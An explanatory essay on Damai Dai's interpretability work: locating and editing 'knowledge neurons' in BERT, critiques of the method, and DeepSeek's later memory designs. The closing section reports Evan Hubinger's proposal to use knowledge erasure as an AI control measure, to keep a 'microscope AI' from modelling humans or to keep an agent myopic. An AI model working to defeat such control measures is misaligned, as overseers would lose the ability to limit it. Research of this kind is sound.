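# Damai Dai and Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers

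## Damai Dai and the idea of feed-forward layers as memory

Damai Dai (代达劢) is a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek whose papers deal largely with how language models store and use knowledge. A language model predicts missing or upcoming words in text, and to do this well it must store a good deal of factual knowledge in its numerical weights. As a doctoral student at Peking University, Dai led a study of where in the model this knowledge might be. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) traced individual facts, such as the capital of Ireland, to about four units each in the language model BERT, then tried to change or erase facts by altering those units' weights. The paper appeared in 2022 at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. If only four units out of tens of thousands carry a fact, an engineer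 could find the fact and perhaps correct it without retraining the model.

Dai did this work during an internship at Microsoft Research, with three co-authors from Microsoft and two from Peking University. Zhifang Sui, one of the Peking University co-authors, also co-wrote most of the papers on Dai's author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive (*Damai Dai*). The longer publication list in dblp, a computer science bibliography (*Damai Dai*), starts in 2017 with a paper on saving bandwidth in panoramic virtual-reality video. Dai then worked on automatic video comments, and the later work focuses on language models and knowledge. Dai's first DeepSeek papers date from January 2024. Dai was still at DeepSeek in 2026, since *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks people who have left the team with an asterisk and lists Dai without one.

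No interview or essay by Dai on AI alignment, safety or governance has come to light in English or Chinese. Dai's colleague Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most human work within ten to twenty years, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. Dai's papers don't show whether Dai agrees.

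### The feed-forward layer as a memory

BERT and DeepSeek's models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. This vector, called the hidden state, passes through a stack of blocks with the same structure, each with two main parts. Self-attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of Ireland is", for example, it can carry information about "Ireland" to the position where the answer belongs. The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running total of what the blocks below have contributed.

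Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Leaving out some constant terms, Dai and colleagues write the layer as

FFN(H) = gelu(H W₁) W₂

where H is the hidden state and W₁ and W₂ are two matrices of learned weights. The first matrix turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers. The function gelu then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. Each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron, and the second matrix turns these activations back into a vector of the original length. In BERT-base, the version that Dai and colleagues studied, the hidden state has 768 numbers and each of the 12 feed-forward layers has 3,072 neurons, which makes 36,864 neurons in all.

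The memory reading comes from looking at the matrices one neuron at a time. Column *i* of W₁ is the neuron's key. The layer multiplies the key with the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products, and the total is high when the two point in similar directions. Row *i* of W₂ is the neuron's value slot, the vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Take a toy layer with three neurons and the hidden state (1, 2):

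| Neuron | Key | Match with (1, 2) | Activation after gelu | Value slot | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3.00 | (2, 0) | (5.99, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.84 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.84) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | −2 | −0.05 | (4, 4) | (−0.18, −0.18) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (5.81, 0.66). Neuron 1's key matches the input best, and that neuron contributes most of the output. Neuron 3 has the largest value slot but contributes little because its key does not match this input well. The example also shows why this interpretation appeals to people who want to edit a model. Setting neuron 1's activation to zero removes its contribution without changing the other two, while rewriting its value slot changes what the layer adds whenever its key matches.

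This arithmetic is not specific to facts. A layer with random weights splits into the same kind of sum, so at this stage "memory" is only a way of reading a formula. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether the keys and values hold anything a person would recognise. They studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text.

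They first studied the keys, drawing ten at random from each layer and collecting the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Layers 1 to 9 mostly picked up surface wording, and layers 10 to 16 mostly picked up topics. Only one student examined each key, and people easily see patterns in 25 snippets, so the average of 3.6 deserves less weight than the contrast between lower and upper layers. Deleting the last word of a snippet also disturbed the upper-layer keys less, which separately supports that contrast.

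The results for the values were weaker. Geva and colleagues translated each value slot into a ranking of the vocabulary, using the matrix with which the model turns its final hidden state into word predictions. They then asked how often the top-ranked word was the one that actually came next in the text that activated the matching key most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5 percent. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so the link between keys and values is real. It is also a long way from a dictionary in which each key looks up its word. (The translation assumes that all layers represent words in the same way, which may be false of the lower ones.)

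Geva and colleagues describe a layer's output as normally a blend of many slots, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with the idea that a handful of neurons store a fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, or hundreds at once. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's whole output favoured a word that no single value slot favoured. Where some slot did agree with its layer, the word was usually a very common one such as "the" or "of". They expected the same of BERT but left it for others to test.

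Researchers still use the key-value reading of feed-forward layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same decomposition and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it, which is about as strongly as the claim should be put.

### Relational facts and cloze prompts

Geva and colleagues had found keys for patterns of text, such as "television shows". To look for facts instead, Dai and colleagues needed a definition of a fact that a computer could work with. They used relational facts, which are triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A cloze prompt turns the triple into a sentence with the tail entity missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". BERT suits this format well because it was trained largely to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.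 Following earlier work by Fabio Petroni and others, Dai and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the right word for the blank.

The criterion is convenient but rather generous, because a correctly filled blank doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. For example, one fact in the paper is that Cao Yunding, a midfielder for the football club Shanghai Shenhua, was born in Shanghai. A model that fills in "Shanghai" may have stored this, or it may have learned to name a big Chinese city as the birthplace of anyone with a Chinese name, or to repeat the city in the name of a player's club.

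On this basis, the paper hypothesizes that feed-forward layers store factual knowledge and that particular neurons, called knowledge neurons, express it. The hypothesis goes beyond Geva and colleagues' finding that keys respond to recurring phrases. It requires neurons that matter for one fact however the prompt is worded, and that matter much less for other facts.

### Memory in Dai's later papers

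Two papers from 2022 build on the view of feed-forward layers as memory slots by adding more slots. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, with Dai as first author, adds slots for factual knowledge; dblp records it as a preprint from August 2022 and a conference paper the year after. *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, by Qingxiu Dong, Dai and others, addresses facts that a model has wrong. Its method, CaliNet, compares the model's scores for a true statement and for false alternatives. If the true statement does not score higher, CaliNet adds a small number of new parameters and trains them on texts that state the fact correctly. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the correction also carried over to question answering after further training. Adding parameters has a practical advantage over editing knowledge neurons, because it does not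 require finding where the old fact is stored.

At DeepSeek, Dai worked with much larger units than individual neurons. Dai was lead author of *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which concerns mixture-of-experts models, a subject Dai had already published on as a student. These models replace a single feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This allows a model to have a great many parameters while keeping the computation per token modest. Experts tend to learn overlapping things, and Dai and the other authors wanted each one to acquire knowledge that the others lack.

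They made two changes. The first splits every expert into *m* smaller ones and activates *m* times as many, which allows far more combinations for the same amount of computation. With 16 experts and two active at a time, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight active, and more than four billion combinations. The second change sets aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that they can hold common knowledge and the other experts need not each learn it. According to the abstract, a model with 2 billion parameters matched one of the older design that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation, and a 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B with about 40 percent of the computation. These results are consistent with experts holding separate knowledge, but efficiency can improve for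 other reasons too.

In January 2026 the memory idea came back in its most literal form. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, with Dai as third author, start from the complaint that a transformer has no way simply to look something up. It has to rebuild familiar items by computation every time. They cite an earlier experiment on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales": at the last word, the first two layers of a model represented little more than the country Wales, and only around the sixth did the hidden state stand for Diana. Their remedy is Engram, a large table of vectors next to the ordinary layers. (The version that Cheng and colleagues published at ACL in July 2026 calls the same module Deep Sparse Embedding.)

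Engram works in four steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in trivial ways, such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary by 23 percent.
2. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and a fixed formula, a hash function, converts each sequence into row numbers in the table. Eight different formulas run in parallel for each length, because two unrelated sequences can land on the same row by accident.
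3. It joins the vectors from those rows together and compares the result with the current hidden state. The comparison yields a gate between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector does not fit the context, the gate falls towards zero and mutes it.
4. It smooths the gated vectors over neighbouring positions and adds the result to the hidden state.

A feed-forward layer compares the hidden state with every one of its keys, whereas Engram computes an address directly from the tokens. A bigger table therefore requires no extra computation, and the computer can fetch the rows before it needs them. When Cheng and colleagues placed a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory outside the graphics processor, text processing slowed by no more than 2.8 percent.

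Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model should be table by moving parameters from experts to the table in steps, while holding the total size and the computation per token constant. The model performed best when the table received 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are unused for any given token, and worse with a larger or smaller share. With about 10 billion parameters, the prediction error on held-out text fell from 1.7248 with experts only to 1.7109 near the best split. The same proportion was best at a smaller scale.

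They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to route between in each mixture-of-experts layer. The other had 55, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for a table.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | recall of facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
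| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval | programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |

The abstract of the January version puts the MMLU gain at 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0. Scores improved least on the two tests of plain recall and most on reasoning, which is odd for a memory module. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table spares the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support, they show that the hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resemble those at about layer 12 of the other model.

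DeepSeek has since used the design in a released model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its main network has 552 billion parameters, and every feed-forward layer in it follows the DeepSeekMoE design. The Engram tables hold another 196 billion parameters, about 26 percent of the total, which is close to the share that did best in the small experiments.

In the January paper, Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the finished model by setting Engram's output to zero, changing nothing else. The model kept only 29 percent (on TriviaQA) to 44 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge. It kept 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

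That conclusion goes further than the test allows. As they acknowledge, the model had never run without its table during training, so some of the collapse may be plain disruption. Their comparison model, which has no table, is a bigger problem for the conclusion. It scores 48.8 on TriviaQA, within two points of the model with a table, so the same training text can put nearly as many facts into ordinary layers. It is also hard to see how a table addressed by two or three neighbouring tokens could hold most facts. It can supply a ready-made vector for "Princess of Wales", but where she was born or whom she married may still come from the layers above. If so, those layers would fail with the table off because they no longer receive a clear signal of who the question is about.

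## Finding the neurons that express a fact

Cheng and colleagues could switch off Engram's table because they had built it as a separate part. BERT has no such part, so Dai and colleagues first had to find the right neurons among 36,864 candidates. Their method scores each neuron on how much it contributes to the right answer and keeps those that score high across different wordings of the prompt. They then silenced or boosted these neurons and measured the effect on the answer. They ran these experiments for a first version of the paper in April 2021 and again, on many more facts, for the 2022 ACL version.

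### From nine prompts to two neurons

The prompts come from ParaRel, a dataset of sentence templates that experts wrote for 38 relations. For example, the relation between a work and its language has the templates "The language of [X] is [Y]" and "[X] was a [Y]-language work". Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations with about nine templates each. For the ACL version, they filled in the head entities of 27,738 facts and ran the prompts through BERT-base-cased.

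For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the method works as follows:

1. Put "Ireland" into each template about capitals, which gives prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __".
2. For each prompt, compute an attribution score for every neuron at the position of the blank. The score estimates how much the neuron contributes to the probability of "Dublin".
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. If the best neuron scores 0.15, the cut-off is 0.03.
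4. Keep only the neurons that pass for most of the prompts. The required share starts at 70 percent, or seven prompts out of nine. Dai and colleagues then move it up or down in steps of 5 points until the facts of that relation have between 2 and 5 neurons on average.

Two neurons survive for Dublin: number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10.

Step 4 is meant to remove neurons that respond to wording. A neuron that reacts to the phrase "is the capital of" scores high on some prompts and low on others, so it drops out. But the nine prompts have more in common than the fact. They all call for the name of a city, and they all have the same answer, so a neuron that pushes "Dublin" in any sentence would pass too. (Later researchers used the same filter to find neurons for grammar.)

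The tuning also makes the number of neurons per fact partly a choice. The ACL version reports an average of 4.13, within the range the tuning aimed for. The first version used fixed thresholds, 0.3 times the highest score and half of the prompts, and reported an average of 5.99. There may be no natural cutoff. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, estimated how strongly each neuron affects the correct answer and added up the effects one neuron at a time. The total grew steadily and levelled off only once they had included every neuron.

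Most of the knowledge neurons are in the top layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that upper layers respond more to topics than to wording. The score may also favour those layers simply because little processing separates them from the final prediction.

Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations share 0.09. So close to a third of a typical fact's neurons are associated with its relation. Dublin is an extreme case, because both of its neurons are among the four listed in the first version for Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan: 1547 in layer 8, 1738 and 2141 in layer 9, and 1122 in layer 10. Since a neuron always adds the same value slot, only scaled up or down, these two can hardly explain why BERT answers "Dublin" for Ireland and "Baku" for Azerbaijan. They might signal that a capital belongs in the blank, but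 even that may be too specific, because neuron 1122 also turned up for the fact that the composer Kurt Schwertsik was born in Vienna.

### What the attribution score measures

The score uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among the things that contributed to it. Let *w* be the activation of one neuron and w̄ the value it has when BERT reads the prompt normally. P(*w*) is the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets *w* by hand. The gradient ∂P/∂*w* is the rate at which that probability changes as the activation changes. The score is

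Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂*w*] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps:

Attr ≈ (w̄/20) × Σ ∂P(*k*w̄/20)/∂*w*, summed over *k* = 1 to 20

Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 3 and the probability of "Dublin" follows the curve P(*w*) = 0.45 + 0.08*w* − 0.01*w*². The probability is then 0.60 at the normal activation and 0.45 at zero, a difference of 0.15. The gradient at the normal activation is only 0.02 because the curve has begun to flatten, and multiplying it by 3 gives 0.06, which badly understates the neuron's contribution. The average gradient over the 20 steps is 0.0485, which gives a score of 0.1455, close to the exact integral of 0.15.

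That 0.15 is also the difference between 0.60 and 0.45, and this is true for any smooth curve. The expression w̄ × ∂P(αw̄)/∂*w* is the derivative of P(αw̄) with respect to α, so integrating it from 0 to 1 gives

Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

As printed, the formula computes how much the probability of the right answer drops when one neuron is set to zero. Running the model twice, once normally and once with the neuron at zero, would give the same number exactly and without gradients.

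The program probably scales all the neurons of a layer together, which is slightly different from varying each neuron alone. Dai, Dong and colleagues released the code, *knowledge-neurons*, with the ACL version. It calculates the scores for a whole relation in one stage and filters the neurons in the next. The ACL version reports an average time of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Varying each neuron alone would take 36,864 × 9 × 20 gradient calculations, or about 6.6 million, which is half a million per second. Scaling a layer's neurons together would take 12 × 9 × 20, or 2,160, because one calculation returns the gradients for the whole layer. That is about 160 per second, a plausible speed for BERT on the graphics processors Dai and colleagues used.

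Moving a layer's neurons together is reasonable, but it changes what the score means. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes a similar method, in which all the activations in a layer change together as the network's input moves away from a neutral starting point. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) explains that integrated gradients are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output being explained. Applied to a whole layer, they add up to the drop in probability from silencing that layer, and each neuron gets a share of it. Suppose either of two neurons is enough on its own to produce "Dublin". Silencing just one changes nothing, so the printed formula gives both a score of zero, whereas raising them from zero together gives both positive scores.

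### Suppression and amplification

To test the chosen neurons, Dai and colleagues set all of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. In the ACL version, it fell by 29.03 percent on average. When they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17 percent. The same interventions on baseline neurons, chosen by raw activation and filtered the same way, changed the probability by only about 1 percent.

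The suppression test partly repeats the step that selected the neurons. If a neuron's score is the drop in probability from silencing it, then silencing a high-scoring neuron must lower the probability. If the program computes the score by scaling a whole layer, the link is looser but still close. The test does add some information because it silences several neurons at once, and their effects could have cancelled out or overlapped. But it uses the same ParaRel prompts that were used to pick the neurons. Choosing the neurons on some prompts and silencing them on others would have been more informative.

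The amplification result adds little to the suppression result, even though the selection of neurons doesn't involve doubling an activation. Zhao and colleagues later shifted the activations of single neurons up and down in small steps, using 1,000 prompts that each model answered correctly and 100 randomly chosen neurons. For 92 percent of the neurons in BERT-base, the probability of the correct answer changed almost linearly for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. If the change is linear, doubling an activation raises the probability by as much as zeroing it lowers it. The two average changes, a 31 percent rise and a 29 percent fall, are about as similar as one would then expect.

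A relative fall of 29 percent can easily leave the answer unchanged. Suppose BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 and "Cork" 0.10. Suppression lowers "Dublin" to about 0.43. Even if "Cork" gained all of the lost probability, it would reach only 0.27, and BERT would still answer "Dublin". In general, a fall of this size cannot change the answer if the second most likely answer started with less than 42 percent of the top answer's probability. For some facts the probability surely falls by more than the average, and those answers may change.

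Relative changes also give equal weight to facts that BERT doesn't know. The score can be computed for any fact with a known correct answer, even if BERT gets it wrong. In a test in the first version of the paper, BERT filled in the right birthplace only 2.62 percent of the time. When the probability of a correct answer drops from 1 percent to 0.71 percent, it counts as much in the average as a drop from 60 percent to 43, though in the first case BERT would probably have given a different answer even before the drop.

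The baseline is weak because it scores neurons by raw activation, and a highly active neuron's value slot may have nothing to do with the answer. On average, the baseline found 3.96 neurons per fact, and two facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them. This overlap of nearly half suggests that the shared neurons are probably active at most blanks, whatever the answer. Beating this baseline shows that an attribution score should take the answer into account, which few people would dispute. Multiplying each activation by its gradient, without the 20 integration steps, would have been a harder baseline to beat and would also have shown whether the integral is worth computing.

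### Activation on web text

For the web-text test, Dai and colleagues used sentences found with the search engine Bing instead of the ParaRel templates. For each fact, they collected up to ten sentences that contain both the head and the tail entity, and blanked out the tail entity. They also collected sentences with only the head entity and blanked out a random word in each. They drew a third set at random from all the sentences they had collected. In the ACL version, the average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.485 on sentences with both entities and about zero on the other two sets.

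So the neurons do respond to sentences that nobody wrote for the experiment. It is less clear what they respond to, because the two sets of sentences also differ in which word is missing. In a sentence with both "Ireland" and "Dublin", the missing word is a city, while in a sentence with only "Ireland" it may be any word. A neuron that becomes active wherever a city's name belongs would produce the same contrast. Sentences about the capitals of other countries would have been a better control, and they might well have activated Dublin's neurons too, since Dublin and Baku share neurons.

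Dai and colleagues also looked at which sentences containing both entities activated the neurons most and least. In the first version, the top sentence for Baku began "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan", with an average activation of 9.40. The bottom sentence, about the time of sunrise in Baku, scored 0.54. They took this as a sign that the neurons capture the relation as well as the two names.

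### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was sceptical of these tests in a 2021 online discussion of the first version. Some of the numbers changed in the ACL version:

| | First version, 2021 | ACL version, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 per relation | 27,738 in all |
| Knowledge neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Change after suppression | −37.03% | −29.03% |
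| Change after amplification | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Comparison | the same neurons, tested on an unrelated fact | neurons with high activation |
| Change in the comparison | −0.39% and −0.15% | about 1% |
| Activation on web text with both entities | 0.451 | 0.485 |

Christiano accepted that silencing about six neurons interferes with recalling a particular fact, and that this reveals something about the model. But the probability of the correct answer fell by less than 40 percent, so most of the knowledge seemed to survive. Even a larger fall wouldn't have shown that the neurons store the fact, because a working system can break when it loses a part that stores nothing. The average fall is smaller in the ACL results, which strengthens the first objection.

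Christiano also saw no evidence that the neurons are used for only one fact. The paper's first version concluded that they are "exclusive to their corresponding factual knowledge", because silencing them lowered the correct probability for an unrelated fact by only 0.39 percent. Christiano thought this was rather a lot for so few neurons. BERT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of certain units so that the network learns to work without them. If silencing each further group of six neurons lowered the probability by another 0.39 percent, silencing a tenth of all neurons would cut it about elevenfold; Christiano's own estimate was fiftyfold. The comparison is loose, because BERT's dropout is applied to the hidden state and not to the feed-forward neurons. Still, the result shows only that the neurons matter more for the chosen fact than for others.

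An open-source replication of the paper's first version, *knowledge neurons*, got similar results for suppression and amplification on the uncased version of BERT-base, with a somewhat larger effect on unrelated facts. Its documentation suggests this may be because the "unrelated" fact sometimes had the same relation, or was even the same fact. The ACL version dropped the comparison with an unrelated fact and reported how many neurons facts share. This is a weaker check on side effects, because silencing one fact's knowledge neurons could impair the model's recall of another fact even if the two share none.

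The ACL version also describes its results more cautiously. Its abstract now presents "preliminary studies" and calls the activation of the neurons "positively" correlated with the expression of facts, where the first version had "highly". It's unclear whether Christiano's comments influenced these changes.

Christiano was also unimpressed by the web-text examples. Neurons selected for responding to "Azerbaijan", "Baku" and "capital" together would be expected to respond less when "capital" is missing. Christiano added that amplifying any neuron with a large gradient on the prompt should produce the same kind of gain, and Zhao and colleagues' straight lines support this.

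Christiano doubted that the attribution method matters much, and suspected that searching directly for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would work better. If the paper's score was computed as printed, the method already amounts to such a search, one neuron at a time. Zhao and colleagues later compared integrated gradients with a much simpler score, the gradient with its sign adjusted to that of the activation. In BERT-base, the simple score had a correlation of 0.9998 with the effects they measured by shifting activations, against 0.736 for integrated gradients. On the larger model Llama2-7B, it took 0.16 seconds instead of 19, and the neurons it picked changed the answer's probability more. Part of its advantage is that it also uses neurons that lower the probability of the answer, which are about as common as those that raise it. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language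 Models* also notes that integrated gradients are hard to apply to models with millions of neurons. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still describes the method among strategies for locating what a model has learned.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) found that the choice of method does make some difference. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, they compared five methods, including integrated gradients, activations and a brute-force search much like the one Christiano had in mind. In one test, they trained a small random set of a model's value slots to memorise a new sentence, froze everything else, and checked which methods could find those slots. In the other, they silenced the neurons that each method linked to a text the model had memorised during ordinary training. Both tests ranked the methods in the same order, and all five showed some ability to find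 the right neurons. The best method was adapted from pruning, which shrinks networks by removing parts they can do without. When Chang and colleagues used it to silence 0.5 percent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the model forgot 57.7 percent of the target text on average. But with every method, silencing the neurons for one text also damaged the model's memory of others.

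## Changing and erasing facts through the neurons

Silencing a fact's neurons makes the right answer less likely. Correcting a fact is harder, because BERT must give a particular new answer without changing its other answers. Dai and colleagues tried to correct facts and erase whole relations by rewriting value slots, without further training. They present both experiments as a proof of concept and leave precise editing to future work.

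### Updating a fact

Suppose the aim is to make BERT name Cork as the capital of Ireland. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the knowledge neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin).
2. Keep only the neurons that fewer than 10 percent of the facts with the same relation share. This is meant to protect the other capitals.
3. Take the word embeddings of "Dublin" and "Cork", the vectors with which BERT represents the two words. From the value slot of each remaining neuron, subtract the embedding of "Dublin" and add eight times the embedding of "Cork".

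If *v* is the value slot, *t* the old answer's embedding and *t′* the new one's, the edit is

*v* → *v* − *t* + 8*t′*

The edit works because BERT chooses a word by comparing the final hidden state with the embedding of every word in its vocabulary, and words whose embeddings point in a similar direction score high. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector added in layer 10 can still be there at the end. An edited neuron with activation *a* adds an extra *a*(8*t′* − *t*), which points mostly towards the embedding of "Cork".

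For example, let both embeddings have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, since city names tend to resemble each other. With an activation of 1, the score of "Cork" rises by 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. The score of "Dublin" changes by 8 × 0.3 − 1, so it also rises, by 1.4. "Cork" gains 6.3 on "Dublin", and 5.6 of that would remain without subtracting the old embedding at all. (This ignores the blocks above the edit and a last transformation before BERT compares the words, and either could change the result.)

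The added vector contains nothing about Ireland, so the edited neurons make "Cork" more likely in any sentence that activates them. Step 2 should limit this by dropping neurons that many other facts share, but it's unclear how it worked in practice. Both of the neurons found for Dublin were also found for Baku, and if enough other capitals share them, no neuron is left to edit. Yet Dai and colleagues report changing about four neurons per fact, which is as many as the average fact has before any are dropped.

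They tested the procedure on ten facts per relation that BERT already knew, trying to replace each answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city. For comparison, they made the same edit to an equal number of random neurons. They measured side effects by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

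| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT no longer gives the old answer | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| BERT gives the intended new answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

With 34 relations, this makes 340 edits. BERT's answer stayed the same in about 175 of them, changed to the intended answer in 117 and changed to a third word in 48. Dai and colleagues expect that editing more neurons per fact would raise the success rate. Doing so would presumably also make BERT predict the new word in more sentences where it doesn't belong.

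Dai and colleagues describe the influence on other facts as small. In their erasing experiments, perplexity on other relations started between 120 and 144. If the same scale applies when changing a fact, the 7.2-point rise in perplexity is 5 or 6 percent, which is modest for one edit. But an engineer would rarely want to correct only one fact. If the damage compounds, ten edits would raise perplexity on everything else by 60 to 80 percent.

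### Are random neurons a fair comparison?

In comments on the first version, Christiano also argued that adding the new word's embedding and subtracting the old one's at any layer should make the new word more likely. Changing any active neuron's value slot this way should therefore have some of the intended effect, along with unwanted effects elsewhere. On this view, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

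The first version showed three examples of updates and no overall success rate. In all three, the edit moved BERT from a wrong answer to the right one, and Christiano pointed out that BERT had probably already assigned the right answer a good deal of probability. The ACL test is much harder because it replaces correct answers that BERT already gave with arbitrary wrong ones. A success rate of 34.4 percent on this test shows that the edit has a real effect.

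The comparison with random neurons doesn't answer Christiano, though. The objection concerns active neurons, and many neurons are close to inactive at any given blank. When *a* is near zero, *a*(8*t′* − *t*) is near zero too, whatever the value slot contains. Christiano's explanation would lead one to expect very few successes with random neurons, just as the knowledge neuron explanation does. (Some of the random neurons must have been active somewhere, or perplexity would not have risen by 10.1. A few very active ones could account for that.)

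A fairer comparison would use neurons that are as active as the knowledge neurons but weren't chosen for their effect on the answer. Dai and colleagues already had a set of very active neurons, the baseline from their earlier tests. On web sentences with both entities, these averaged an activation of 2.472, about five times that of the knowledge neurons, so editing them should promote the new word about five times as strongly. But they were nearly as active on random sentences (2.244), where the knowledge neurons were close to inactive, so the new word would probably turn up everywhere.

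So the attribution method may well help with editing by finding neurons that are inactive most of the time. That would explain why an edit does limited damage, but it is a weaker claim than saying the fact is stored in those neurons.

### Erasing a relation

To erase a relation, Dai and colleagues collect the knowledge neurons of all its facts, keep the 20 that appear most often, and set their value slots to zero. These neurons then add nothing to the hidden state for any input. When updating a fact, by contrast, they avoid neurons that many facts share.

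They erased four relations that often involve personal information. If perplexity here refers only to the missing word, which Christiano found unclear in the first version, then dividing 1 by it gives the typical probability of the right answer:

| Erased relation | Perplexity, erased relation | Typical probability of the right answer | Perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 0.07% → 0.03% | 120.3 → 121.6 |
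| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 3.6% → 2.6% | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 0.04% → 0.02% | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 1.7% → 0.7% | 138.0 → 151.9 |

Erasing more than doubled perplexity for three of the relations, but BERT's accuracy on two of those was already low. In the first version of the paper, its accuracy before erasing was 2.62 percent for places of birth and 1.09 percent for occupations. Accuracy was higher for citizenship, where perplexity rose by only 36.7 percent. The work location result supports the method best, though it also had the largest side effect, a 10.1 percent rise in perplexity on other relations.

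For privacy, the method is both too broad and too weak. Someone who wants a model to forget one person's place of birth has no reason to remove everyone else's. The model may also still output the right answer after that answer's probability has halved.

The first version of the paper erased relations by filling the neurons' slots with the embedding of BERT's placeholder for unknown words instead of zeros. Accuracy on the erased relations fell by roughly half. Christiano found this more impressive than the results for single facts, but worried that an edited neuron would push the model toward a meaningless word whenever it was active, which could disrupt the model without removing any knowledge. Setting the slots to zero avoids this problem.

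The ACL version still doesn't compare its erasing with a baseline, such as zeroing 20 random neurons or the 20 most active ones. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a random baseline for larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Switching off 3,000 random neurons barely changed the models' answers, whereas switching off 3,000 neurons chosen for a relation lowered accuracy on that relation. This supports the idea that some neurons matter for a relation whichever entity the question is about. The erasing was incomplete, however, since switching off the same 3,000 neurons affected some facts of a relation much more than others.

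### Hubinger's proposed safety use

The online discussion that Christiano joined began when Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, posted enthusiastically about the paper's first version. Hubinger found updating facts more striking than erasing them, but thought erasing had the more concrete use in AI safety if it could be scaled up to remove all the relevant knowledge.

Hubinger had two uses for erasing in mind. One was for "microscope AI", the proposal that people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act in the world. Erasing could ensure that such a system doesn't model humans. The other was to keep an agent myopic (not planning for the long term) by removing whatever it uses to model the future.

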